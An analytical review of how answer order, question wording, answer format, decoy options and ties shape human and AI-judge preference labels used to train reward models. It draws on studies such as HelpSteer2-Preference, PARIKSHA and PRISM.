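Better evidence that position affects human votes comes from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites. Until August 2009, the sites listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, and after that in random order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, a 2019 analysis, found that users were up to 30 per cent more likely to choose an older answer when it came first than when the order was random. The advantage of first place grew with the number of answers on the page, so it is probably well below 30 per cent when there are only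 two. Volunteers browsing a website can also stop reading after one good answer, which paid annotators are not supposed to do.

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 11,604 votes from programmers using an assistant in their daily work. Each vote was a choice between two code completions, shown one above the other. Users pressed Tab to accept the top one and Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, so any preference for the top one could be due to Tab being easier to press. Chi and colleagues randomized the order of the completions for this reason.

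*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) later reused these votes but kept only those for the second completion, because users may accept the first after barely looking at the alternative. The filter probably removes many careless votes. It also leaves the preferred completion second in every pair, so an AI judge that always picked the second would get a perfect score unless the testers reshuffled the order within each pair.

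### A position term in the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model has no term for position, but Davidson and Beaver extended it with one in 1977. Writing the term as a bonus d for the response in second place:

P(second preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(first) − r(second) − d))

A positive d favours the second response and a negative d favours the first. If the whole lean in HelpSteer2-Preference came from position, and all pairs were evenly matched, then:

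d = ln(41.6 / 36.5) = 0.13

The same calculation gives 0.11 for *Social Arena*. Both are about three times the 0.04 that the Gallup telephone experiments imply. (If many of the pairs were lopsided, d would have to be somewhat larger to produce the same lean, because position rarely changes a choice between clearly unequal responses.)

How much harm a given d does depends on which response gets the bonus. A response that 60 per cent of annotators would prefer if position had no effect scores 0.405 higher than the other response.

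| Placement of the better response | Share of wins, d = 0.13 | Share of wins, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always second | 63.1% | 80.3% |
| Always first | 56.8% | 35.6% |
| Random | 59.96% | 57.9% |

With d at 0.13, random order removes practically all of the distortion. If d is 1, the lean is very strong, and the second of two equally good responses wins 73 per cent of the time. Random order still helps, but the better response wins only 57.9 per cent of comparisons. Fitting a reward model to those labels without a position term would give a gap of 0.32 instead of 0.405, about a fifth too small, but would still rank the two responses correctly. Whatever the size of d, the better response wins more than half of a large set of randomly ordered comparisons, because each response gets the bonus equally often.

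If the order isn't randomised, position can correlate with features of the text. Suppose a developer always shows its current model's response first and a new model's second. At a d of 0.13, the new model gains about three percentage points from its position in close comparisons, and the reward model will attribute that gain to whatever distinguishes the new model's writing, such as longer introductions or more headings. The two explanations for the HelpSteer2 lean could therefore compound each other. If stronger models' responses more often came second and annotators also favoured the second position, the labels overstate how much better those models are.

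Someone who downloads a dataset can't remove position bias from the votes by shuffling the responses afterwards. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, combined three sets of human preferences, including public votes from Arena, and randomised the order of the responses in each pair. The human-preferred response was then second almost exactly 50 per cent of the time. This is a result of the shuffle, so it can't tell us whether people favoured one position when they voted. Any such lean is still in the labels, but can no longer be detected from the order of the responses.

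A record of the order that annotators actually saw helps. Chi and colleagues logged which model was on top for every vote. If models appear in both positions, an analyst can use such a log to estimate the position effect, d, along with the models' scores, and then leave d out when ranking the models.

### What a flip test adds

In a flip test, annotators see the same pair of responses twice, with the positions swapped the second time. This compares how each response does in the first position with how it does in the second. The raw share of wins for the first position compares different responses, so it may partly reflect differences in their quality.

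When a pair of responses is shown in both orders and the same response wins each time, something other than position, such as quality, decided the result. If the winner changes, annotators chose either the response shown first both times or the response shown second both times. Inconsistent annotators with no position preference will produce these two results equally often, while a position effect makes one of them more common.

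The position term gives the expected ratio. Suppose response A scores s higher than response B. The odds that second place wins are exp(d − s) when A is first and exp(d + s) when A is second. If the two judgments are independent, then:

(second place wins twice) / (first place wins twice) = exp(d − s) × exp(d + s) = exp(2d)

Because the quality gap s cancels out, researchers can pool close and lopsided pairs without knowing which model wrote each response. If d is 0.13, the ratio is 1.30, so for every 100 pairs in which the response shown first wins both times, there are 130 in which the response shown second does.

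Researchers more often report the share of verdicts that change when the responses are swapped. This measure is insensitive for human annotators, because they change their minds about close pairs even when the order stays the same. With two equally good responses and a d of 0.13, independent judgments would differ 50.2 per cent of the time after a swap and 49.8 per cent of the time after a plain repetition. A position effect large enough to produce the entire HelpSteer2 lean would add less than half a percentage point to the share of changed verdicts.

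In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) ran a large flip test with people. Annotators in India used a smartphone app to compare answers from 30 models in ten languages. They chose one response or a tie and had to record a spoken reason. Three annotators judged each comparison, and the majority verdict counted. Watts and colleagues repeated a tenth of the comparisons, nearly 2,000, with the sides swapped, and on average more than 90 per cent of the verdicts stayed the same. Each model appeared equally often on both sides, and neither side had a noticeable advantage overall.

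This is good evidence against a large position effect, at least in that task, but it can't exclude a small one. If 8 per cent of the verdicts changed, a d of 0.13 would split those changes about 89 to 69, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven roughly one time in ten. The majority vote also hides changes by individual annotators. The models ranged from GPT-4o to small ones that made frequent grammatical errors in some of the languages, so many comparisons were probably too easy for position to matter.

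The human evidence suggests that position shifts choices by a few percentage points at most when paid annotators compare two chatbot responses. The direction is less certain. Most of the raw shares favour the second response, but the clearest lean in HelpSteer3-Preference and the effect on Stack Exchange are both towards the first. A developer would therefore be unwise to apply a fixed correction estimated from someone else's data.

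### Position effects in AI judges

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues describe their annotators' lean of 5.1 points as small compared with the 25 to 75 per cent that Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 for GPT-4 and Claude. Those models are long out of date, and the comparison is not quite fair. Zheng and colleagues swapped the responses and measured how often the verdict followed the position, whereas the 5.1 points are a net figure, in which annotators who favour the first response cancel out those who favour the second.

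The net figure is available for AI judges too. Wedgwood and colleagues asked three models to judge 27,734 pairs of responses, with the order within each pair randomised. They left out prompts with an objectively correct answer, so most of the choices were matters of taste.

| Judge | Chose first | Chose second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, HelpSteer2-Preference | 36.5% | 41.6% | 5.1 |
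| People, *Social Arena* | 39.2% | 43.6% | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 53.1% | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 61.2% | 22.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.9% | 52.1% | 4.2 |

Two of the three models are about level with people on this measure. The human figures may partly reflect stronger models appearing more often in one position, but random ordering rules that out for the AI judges. The difference is also only a minimum for the share of verdicts that depend on position, because leans toward the first and second response cancel out. At least 22% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts would have changed if the responses had been swapped.

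Newer models are less affected by the order of the responses. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave model judges 439 questions on topics from programming to role play, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They sent each prompt twice in the same order and once with the responses swapped, then subtracted the changes that repetition alone produced. After this subtraction, swapping changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The figures for two judges from 2024 were 37 and 21. The subtraction works better for the 2026 models than it would for people, because those models repeated at least nine in ten of their verdicts on these questions.

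The same experiment included eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. They are far cheaper, but all eight had a clear position bias, and swapping the two responses changed up to 24 verdicts in 100. Every prompt told the judges to ignore the order of the responses, so an instruction is evidently not enough to remove the bias. Swapping can also change a model's probability a lot without changing its verdict, which matters if a developer uses the probability as a reward in training.

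Small open models remain very sensitive to the order of responses. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Swapping the two responses changed 32 to 50 per cent of verdicts on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with known answers, and 17 to 38 per cent on the more conversational MT-Bench. Repeating the same order changed none of 100 verdicts, so the changes were not random. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive. Within one family, the 8-billion-parameter model changed more of its JudgeBench verdicts than the 4-billion-parameter model.

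The figure also depends on how researchers extract the verdict. A common shortcut is to ignore the model's written answer and take whichever verdict has the highest probability as its first word. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, looked at 924 pairs for which the judge would not have started its answer with a verdict. With the shortcut, 89.7 per cent of those verdicts changed when the responses were swapped, compared with 47.5 per cent when the model finished writing. The shortcut hardly affected accuracy in most conditions, so it could mislead someone auditing a judge for bias much more than someone who only wants its verdicts.

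AI judges also differ in whether they favour the first or the second response. In *PerSo*, where the models saw the options in random order, 12 of 15 chose the first option between 45 and 58 per cent of the time, while the other three favoured the second. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses 27 runs with older models, in which the rate of choosing the first text ranged from 11 to 92 per cent. One GPT-3.5 judge chose the first text 11 per cent of the time in one run and 49 per cent in another, though both runs made the same comparison on the same day. When the order is balanced, a judge that always picks the first text gives each competitor exactly half the wins, so an analyst who saw only the totals would conclude that the judge had no preference between them.

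### What changes when a model replaces the annotator

Position bias is no longer a strong reason to prefer human annotators to the best judges of 2026, but it can still be a reason to prefer them to cheap or small judges, unless the developer asks for every verdict in both orders. If the judge returns probabilities, averaging the two verdicts cancels the position effect, because each response has appeared once in each position. Lukassen and colleagues found that this changed the accuracy of the typed decision models by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. Asking twice doubles the cost, but the median 2026 language-model judge cost 37 times as much as the median typed decision model, so two calls to the latter are still much cheaper. Asking people twice is much more expensive, and they may remember their first answer.

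When a judge returns only a verdict, treating pairs on which the two orders disagree as ties seems sensible for the small judges. Shaik and colleagues found that the verdict in the original order was correct on 47 to 51 per cent of such pairs, no better than chance, compared with 60 to 69 per cent of pairs where both orders agreed. Agreement is therefore some evidence of a better verdict, but a judge can be wrong in both orders.

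Developers who check an AI judge against human labels also need to randomize the order of the responses. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) reports that AI labels matched human ones 63.0 per cent of the time when the human-preferred response came first and 69.3 per cent when it came second. If we treat the pairs as alike, these figures imply a position term of 0.14, almost exactly the value for the human annotators in HelpSteer2-Preference. A developer who stored the preferred response second would overestimate the judge's agreement with humans by about three points, and one who stored it first would underestimate it by the same amount.

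## How question wording and answer format change the preferred response

Developers who randomize the order of two responses still have to decide how to word the question and whether annotators should choose the better response or rate each one separately. In an early experiment, ratings and choices disagreed about which response was better more often than they agreed, although much of the disagreement came from ties.

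### Ratings against direct choices

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and pairwise choices on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. One group of 13 crowdworkers rated single responses from 1 to 7. Another group of 13 saw the two responses side by side and chose one or "equal". The researchers combined three workers' answers for each item, then converted the ratings into choices. A 5 against a 4 became a win for the response rated 5, and equal ratings became a tie. The table gives the share of pairs with each combination of results.

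| | Choice: tie | Choice: response 1 | Choice: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings tied | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Response 1 rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Response 2 rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave different results for 59.4 per cent of pairs. But in three-quarters of these disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners for only 14.2 per cent of all pairs. Where both produced a winner, it was the same one 66 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

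Tied ratings were almost certain to cause disagreement between ratings and choices. About 80 per cent of the ratings were above 4, so two decent responses often got the same number. A worker who thinks one response deserves 5.4 and the other 4.6 has to give both a 5, but can still choose the first when they are side by side. Workers also saw an instruction on the choice screen to use "equal" sparingly, while nothing discouraged them from giving equal ratings.

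Agreement of 66 per cent is still low, but the two groups contained different people, who would have disagreed somewhat even with the same format. Bansal and colleagues measured such disagreement among the workers who made direct choices. A fourth worker matched the majority of the other three 62.7 per cent of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, the ratings and choices in the table agreed about as often, 63.1 per cent of the time. The format probably still caused some of the disagreement, because two verdicts that each combine three people should agree more often than one such verdict and a single worker's choice. To find out how much, the researchers would have needed a second group making direct choices.

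The study also used the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo to judge 42,000 pairs in both formats, which rules out differences between people as a cause of disagreement. The model's ratings and choices disagreed 58 per cent of the time. This figure includes a strong position effect, because the study asked for each choice with the responses in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the verdict changed. In a third format, people rated the two responses side by side. These ratings disagreed with the ratings of single responses on 58 per cent of pairs, so seeing a second response may matter more than whether the annotator gives a number or a choice.

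Ratings and choices can agree much more often when annotators see both responses and give both a rating for each and a choice between them, as in HelpSteer2-Preference. Someone who has just rated one response 4 and the other 3 is unlikely to choose the one rated 3. In the guidelines for the successor dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues told annotators to base the choice on ratings, calling a response "better" if it deserved an overall rating one or two points higher and "much better" if the gap was at least two.

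### Why a careful person can choose one response and rate the other higher

In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern psychologists call preference reversal.

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, explain such reversals without assuming that people's tastes change between the two tasks. People price a nearly certain prize accurately because it is easy to compare with a sum of money. A long shot is harder to compare with money, so people price it closer to the middle of the range on offer, which is too high. When people valued each bet by naming an equally attractive chance of winning a fixed prize, the overall pattern of reversals disappeared.

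Annotators may favor one response when they rate each separately and another when they compare them directly. An annotator rating poems one at a time from 1 to 7 may give an unusual poem a cautious 5 because it is hard to place on the scale, and give a competent greeting-card verse a 6. When both poems are on the screen, the same annotator may prefer the unusual one.

Christopher Hsee's research in the 1990s suggests a second reason, which is that qualities that are hard to judge alone matter more when people can compare options. Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries and an intact cover, the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, since a torn cover is plainly bad but few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have. People who saw both offered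 more for the one with 20,000 entries.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug. Response A is short and correct, and warns against chlorine bleach, which damages wool. Response B is three times as long and explains how stains set, but recommends diluted bleach in its fourth step. An annotator who reads only B may be unsure about the bleach and judge mainly on thoroughness. An annotator who reads both can see that they contradict each other, and so has a reason to check. In the table, each quality has a score out of 10, and only the weights change.

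| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8 | 5 |
| Thoroughness | 5 | 7 |
| Overall when read alone (accuracy 30%, thoroughness 70%) | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Overall when side by side (50% each) | 6.5 | 6.0 |

The annotator rates B higher but chooses A when comparing the two, even though their view of each quality doesn't change. They choose A whenever accuracy has more than 40 per cent of the weight.

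But seeing both responses could also help B. A looks complete on its own, because the annotator has no way to see what it leaves out, but it may look thin next to B. Whether comparison favours accuracy or length therefore depends on which the annotator found harder to judge alone.

The explanations that Bansal and colleagues collected from workers don't settle the direction of the effect either. According to their abstract, people rated denser responses higher but favoured accuracy when comparing responses. One of their main examples shows the opposite. The prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question, and neither response contained a blank. Workers who rated the responses separately gave the first a 4 and the second, which was longer, a 2, mostly because it broke more of the prompt's rules. Two of the three workers who compared the responses preferred the second, and one of those two found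 the first "kind of boring in comparison". Perhaps workers comparing two responses ignore a fault that both share.

### What a trained model takes from each format

To see whether the format affects training, Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices. Alpaca-7B then wrote 64 responses to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. People judged the selected responses against those of an older OpenAI model, using both ratings and choices.

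When people made direct choices, selecting Alpaca's responses with the reward model trained on choices raised its win rate by 11.2 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the model trained on ratings. When people gave ratings, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points. Each reward model did better in the format it was trained on, but the 0.7-point difference under ratings is well within sampling error, and the 5.9-point difference under choices is only about two standard errors. But the pattern recurred with another kind of reward model and GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. The version trained on ratings led by 5.7 points when the judge gave ratings and trailed by 3.4 when it made choices.

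A developer who uses the same answer format for training and evaluation may overestimate how much the model has improved. The choice of format may have little effect on broader tests of ability. In *AIR* (2025), AI annotators scored responses either singly or in pairs, and models trained on the two sets of labels averaged 42.7 and 41.7, respectively, on a set of benchmarks.

### Changing what the question asks for

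With the same answer format, a developer can ask annotators which response is better, which is more helpful, or which they would use. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned these questions to annotators judging the same chatbot responses. The evidence comes mostly from people who answered several questions about each pair of responses.

*Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) had annotators compare short dialogues led by human and AI tutors on conciseness, engagement, empathy and scaffolding (guiding a student towards the answer). The first five annotators judged the same 30 pairs. They favoured the AI tutor in 45 per cent of judgments on conciseness, 53 per cent on both engagement and empathy, and 59 per cent on scaffolding. One of them favoured the AI in 12 of the 30 pairs on conciseness and in 27 on scaffolding. When annotators are asked only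 which tutor is "better", their choice could therefore depend heavily on which of these qualities they have in mind. The differences are not framing effects, because each question was about a different quality and a tutor can be both wordier and better at guiding.

Even questions that seem closer in meaning can produce different preferences. In *I understand your perspective* (2026), people read a post stating an opinion and two replies, one by a person and one by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They said whether they agreed with each reply, then chose the one more likely to change the writer's view. In 42 of 100 cases they agreed with only one reply, and in five of those they chose the one they hadn't agreed with as more persuasive. In the other 58 cases they agreed with both or neither, but they chose the AI's reply in 49 of them. A developer who asked only about agreement would have recorded those 58 cases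 as ties and missed the strong preference for the AI's replies.

Asking people whether an option is acceptable can hide which option they prefer. *InterSocialBench* (2026) asked people which actions by a companion robot were appropriate and which one they preferred. In one scenario, 12 people called quiet companionship appropriate but only one preferred it, while 11 of the 16 valid preferences were for the robot to return to its dock. Ratings can also change when only the wording of the judged text changes, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found with reworded harm prompts.

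### An experiment with driving routes

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, did randomly assign the question, but their participants compared routes in a simple computer game. In the game, a van crosses a grid, usually losing one point per move. It can collect coins worth one point each, gains 50 points at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. Participants learned these rules before comparing pairs of short routes, most of them three moves long.

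Two sensible ways to judge a route are by the points it has earned so far, called its partial return, and by how far it falls short of the best possible driving, called its regret. A route that picks up a coin while heading away from the destination can have earned more points so far than another route and still be the worse decision.

The researchers tried to steer people towards one rule or the other by displaying each route's points or regret beside it, training people to work out the relevant figure, or changing only the question. Control groups got none of this. The table shows how often people's choices matched the encouraged rule.

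| Intervention | Rule encouraged | Control group | Steered group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figures | Points so far | 48.6% | 75.3% | 39 to 42 |
| | Best decisions | 55.9% | 75.8% | 42 to 43 |
| Training | Points so far | 53.7% | 75.5% | 10 |
| | Best decisions | 68.8% | 75.4% | 10 |
| Training, then a different game | Points so far | 60.0% | 86.3% | 10 |
| | Best decisions | 72.9% | 72.6% | 10 |
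| Changing only the question | Points so far | 54.8% | 65.2% | 9 |
| | Best decisions | 69.9% | 68.7% | 9 |

Displaying the figures had a large effect, even though nobody told participants to use them. Developers couldn't do the same for chatbots, because they would need to know each response's true score in advance. Training is more practical, and it also worked, at least for the rule of comparing points so far. But the trained groups were also asked a question that named the rule, such as which path had the highest "score so far", so the gain can't be attributed to training alone.

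In the third experiment, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Changing it to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" raised agreement with the points rule by 10.4 percentage points. Changing it to "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no real difference, perhaps because people already judged routes that way when they answered the neutral question.

The researchers' significance test overstates the evidence for the 10-point effect because it treats each choice as independent, although the roughly 440 choices in each group came from nine people. If individuals' rates of following the rule had a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference would have a standard error of nearly 6 points. On the same assumption, the 22-point effect of training people to count the points earned so far would be about four standard errors. The researchers also excluded 33 of the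 60 participants for failing comprehension or attention checks.

One experiment tested whether training carries over to a different game. After learning a rule in the van game, people compared routes for a spaceship with different rewards and penalties. Those who had learned to count the points so far still did so, but training in the best-decisions rule had no apparent effect. That group found it harder to focus and felt less able to apply the rule, so the researchers suspect fatigue. The groups of ten people may also have been too small to show an effect, since the same training had raised agreement by only 6.6 points in the van game.

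Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, the researchers asked one group which path they would prefer "to start with". They hoped this wording would draw attention to where the van ended up as well as what it had earned. Instead, the answers moved significantly towards the best-decisions rule.

Choices that follow a rule can still be poor training data for a reward model. The group trained to count the points earned so far followed the rule well, but the reward functions learned from their choices often led to poor driving. Adding a constant to the value of every move changes the totals of any two three-move routes by the same amount, so comparing those routes cannot reveal the constant, even though it determines whether the van should finish the trip or keep driving. Performance improved when the researchers added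 50 artificial comparisons in which one route reached the destination early.

Training can also make people apply a standard they don't fully share. People trained to count points so far rated their agreement with that rule 4.2 on average, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), while those trained in the best-decisions rule rated their agreement with it 6.3. A developer may want annotators to apply its own standard, but it should not then describe the labels as what annotators prefer.

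Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that chatbot training mostly treats a response as a single step, which makes the two rules equivalent. Their effect sizes are therefore poor estimates for ordinary pairwise comparisons. The distinction could matter more in long conversations, where a reply that pleases the user now may make the task harder later. They also cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their judgments when they believed their answers would train an AI, sometimes overriding their own view to teach it a norm. Telling annotators what their labels are for may therefore affect their answers as much as the question's wording does.

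### When annotators rank several responses at once

Some developers ask annotators to rank more than two responses at once, which is cheaper per comparison because a ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these pairs relies on Luce's axiom, which assumes that the odds of preferring one response to another don't depend on the other responses shown.

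In the attraction effect, which Huber and colleagues reported in consumer research in 1982, people choose an option more often after the experimenter adds a decoy that is clearly worse than that option but not clearly worse than its rival. Suppose response A is accurate and brief, response B is detailed but less accurate, and the decoy, C, is a version of A with a small error and a missing step. C is worse than A in both accuracy and detail, but still more accurate than B.

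*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows how the effect can arise if people give options credit for their rank on each quality, not only for coming first. Suppose an annotator scores each response by how many others it beats on each quality, with a weight of 0.45 for accuracy and 0.55 for detail.

| On the screen | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
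| A and B | 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0 = 0.45 | 0.45 × 0 + 0.55 × 1 = 0.55 |
| A, B and C | 0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 1 = 1.45 | 0.45 × 0 + 0.55 × 2 = 1.10 |

The annotator prefers B when shown only A and B, but prefers A when C is also shown. A reward model trained on the three-way ranking would learn to score A above B, with no information that this preference depended on C. This could happen without a deliberate decoy, because several samples from the same language model often include a weaker near-copy of a good response.

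No one seems to have published a measurement of the attraction effect in human preference data for chatbots. The closest evidence comes from people who judged search results. *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024) describes an experiment by Eickhoff in which crowdworkers saw one relevant document and two irrelevant ones. When one irrelevant document was distinctly worse than the other, workers tended to rate the better one as more relevant.

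AI models don't necessarily show the same effect. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) added options to a task in which an AI model sorts bank customers' messages into categories. Most extra options changed the model's top choice for 5 to 6 per cent of messages, and a clone of an existing option changed it for 15 per cent. An option that resembled the wrong answer took support away from that answer, which is the opposite of attraction. If people reacted the same way, adding a near-copy of a good response would split that response's support.

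The attraction effect should be weak when two responses are easy to compare. In Shubatt and Yang's model, people compare options imprecisely and use every available comparison as a clue to quality. Seeing that A clearly beats the decoy, C, is evidence that A is good, which helps an annotator who cannot decide between A and B. It adds little if the annotator already knows that B is wrong, for example because it recommends bleach for wool. The effect should therefore be largest when each response has a different strength. Choices are also noisiest in those comparisons. In Shubatt and Yang's data, people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict their own earlier choice when the trade-offs were hardest than when they were easiest. Annotators also have to recognize that the decoy is worse, which is harder with long texts than with phone plans.

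*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a test for AI judges that would work equally well with people. The judge sees responses A and B alongside a third response, C, and then alongside D instead. The test checks whether the judge's ranking of A and B changes. With people, researchers would also need to repeat one of the sets to see how often the ranking changes when the responses stay the same.

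### Ties and "don't know"

How often annotators call a tie seems to depend a good deal on how freely the instructions allow it. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators could mark two answers as equally good, and did so in 39 of 96 comparisons. Bansal and colleagues' workers saw an on-screen instruction to use the option sparingly, and produced ties for 31 per cent of pairs. In the tutoring comparisons, annotators were told to call a tie only when absolutely necessary, and the first five did so in 5 of 600 judgments. The materials also differed, so the instructions may not explain all of the variation.

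How a developer handles ties affects the scores. Suppose 36 per cent of annotators prefer response A, 24 per cent prefer response B and 40 per cent call a tie. If the developer discards the ties, A wins 60 per cent of the remaining labels and the gap between the two Bradley–Terry scores is 0.405. If each tie counts as half a win for both responses, A's share is 56 per cent and the gap is 0.24.

Forcing a choice gives the second result if undecided annotators pick at random, but they may instead choose by something easy to see, such as length. The replies that people found equally agreeable but not equally persuasive suggest that forced choices can also reveal real leanings. The strength of a preference helps show how much a choice means. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They favoured the same response again 74 per cent of the time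 when they had called it much better, and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons the difference could be chance, but the researchers used only the stronger preferences to test models.

A "don't know" option separates annotators who cannot judge two responses from those who judge them equal. If an annotator cannot tell whether either of two explanations of a drug interaction is correct, a label of "equal" would record a judgment they did not make. Survey researchers have long disagreed about offering the option. Some think it invites satisficing, and others argue that forcing people to invent an opinion makes the data worse.

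Annotators have rarely used a "don't know" option so far. Eckman and colleagues report that when Beck and colleagues offered it to half the annotators in their 2022 tweet experiment, fewer than 3 per cent chose it, and the distribution of labels did not change. People choose "don't know" far more often in opinion surveys that first ask whether they have a view. Perhaps tweets are easy to form an opinion about, or paid workers feel they should always have an answer. Even rare expressions of uncertainty can be informative. Eckman and colleagues also describe a language-labelling project by Bassignana and Plank in which annotators flagged uncertainty more often in some genres of text, and the trained model also performed worse on those genres.

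A clearer question may reduce uncertainty. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' training experiment, people without special training were asked "Which path do you prefer?" and said they couldn't tell in 27 of 500 comparisons. Other people learned a rule and were asked a question that named it. They said they couldn't tell in 3 comparisons when the rule was about points so far, and in 9 when it was about best decisions.

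## What repeated and secretly swapped judgments show

The idea that context shifts a person's judgment assumes that they would otherwise have given a particular answer. If annotators choose between two responses more or less at random, they have no preference for the context to distort, which is a bigger problem for the developer than question order. Researchers have investigated this by having the same person judge the same item twice, and by secretly swapping the response an annotator chose for the one they rejected.

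Survey researchers have worried about this since at least 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly correlated. Many respondents seemed to answer without having an opinion, and survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Others may construct a preference on the spot, a process Paul Slovic described in 1995. A constructed preference still carries information, since someone who would choose response A in three contexts out of four leans towards A, but a non-attitude carries none even if the developer asks repeatedly.

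### Two scores from the same person

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for both in two public datasets. In the first, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They scored each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software stored the score as a number up to 100 but didn't show it to them. In the second, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be for an AI to answer each of 150 prompts.

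Ghafouri and colleagues used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 per cent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7 per cent) in PluriHarms.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given clearly different scores to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, mostly because they could not think of a preference that anyone might have about a greeting or a plain fact. They classified 14 as constructed preferences, including scores of 87 and 54 that one person gave to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model,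 which a reader could find either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like mistakes, such as a score of 91 for a response that only repeated the user's words, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

In PluriHarms nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of similar prompts. They found seven pairs and judged three to be the same request in different words. On those three, 16.7 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

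### How much of this is instability?

The 44 repeats cannot show how common such contradictions are, because they were included only if the scores differed by at least 15 points. Kirk and colleagues had already looked at identical responses to opening prompts without that condition. The number of cases was coincidentally also 44, and the same person's scores differed by a median of 1 point and an average of 5.8. When different people scored an identical response, the gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 35.4 points, so most of the variation was between people.

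Kirk and colleagues' figures may overstate how consistent people are. Almost all the duplicate answers arose because two related models gave the same answer to one prompt, so the participant saw both copies on one screen and could match the sliders. This measures how precisely people use a slider more than whether they would give the same score a week later.

The 44 contradictory cases may have a similar origin. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two responses from the same model, and a model sometimes writes the same text twice. Several of the published examples come from mid-conversation, including a thank-you for investment advice that few people would type word for word twice. If both copies were on one screen, the difference between their scores is not a change over time, and carelessness becomes a more likely explanation. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly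 50, the score an untouched slider would record if it started in the middle.

Some repeats, perhaps including the greeting, probably come from separate conversations, where the other responses on the screen may have been different. Range–frequency theory predicts that a plain greeting will score higher beside three garbled replies than beside three friendlier ones. Someone with a stable ranking of greetings could therefore give the same greeting very different scores. That would be a context effect on a real preference, but Ghafouri and colleagues would have counted it as a sign that there was no preference.

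Their finding that every contradiction about generic content was a non-attitude is also weaker than it sounds. They classified the contradictions partly by type of content, so a strong association between content type and classification was nearly guaranteed.

The figure of 35.7 per cent for PluriHarms has a different problem, because it includes justified differences in ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged that four of the seven pairs differed in harmfulness, for instance because one prompt asked for more personal details about schoolchildren. On those pairs, about 106 of the differences came from annotators who rightly rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. Without these, the share of inconsistent ratings falls to about 20 per cent.

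Another claim, that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4 per cent of similar pairs, seems to rest on a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs. Four responses to an opening prompt make six pairs, so 8,011 conversations would produce up to 48,066 pairs of rival responses. If the pool consists of those pairs, the figure mostly counts cases where annotators gave different scores to different responses, as they were supposed to.

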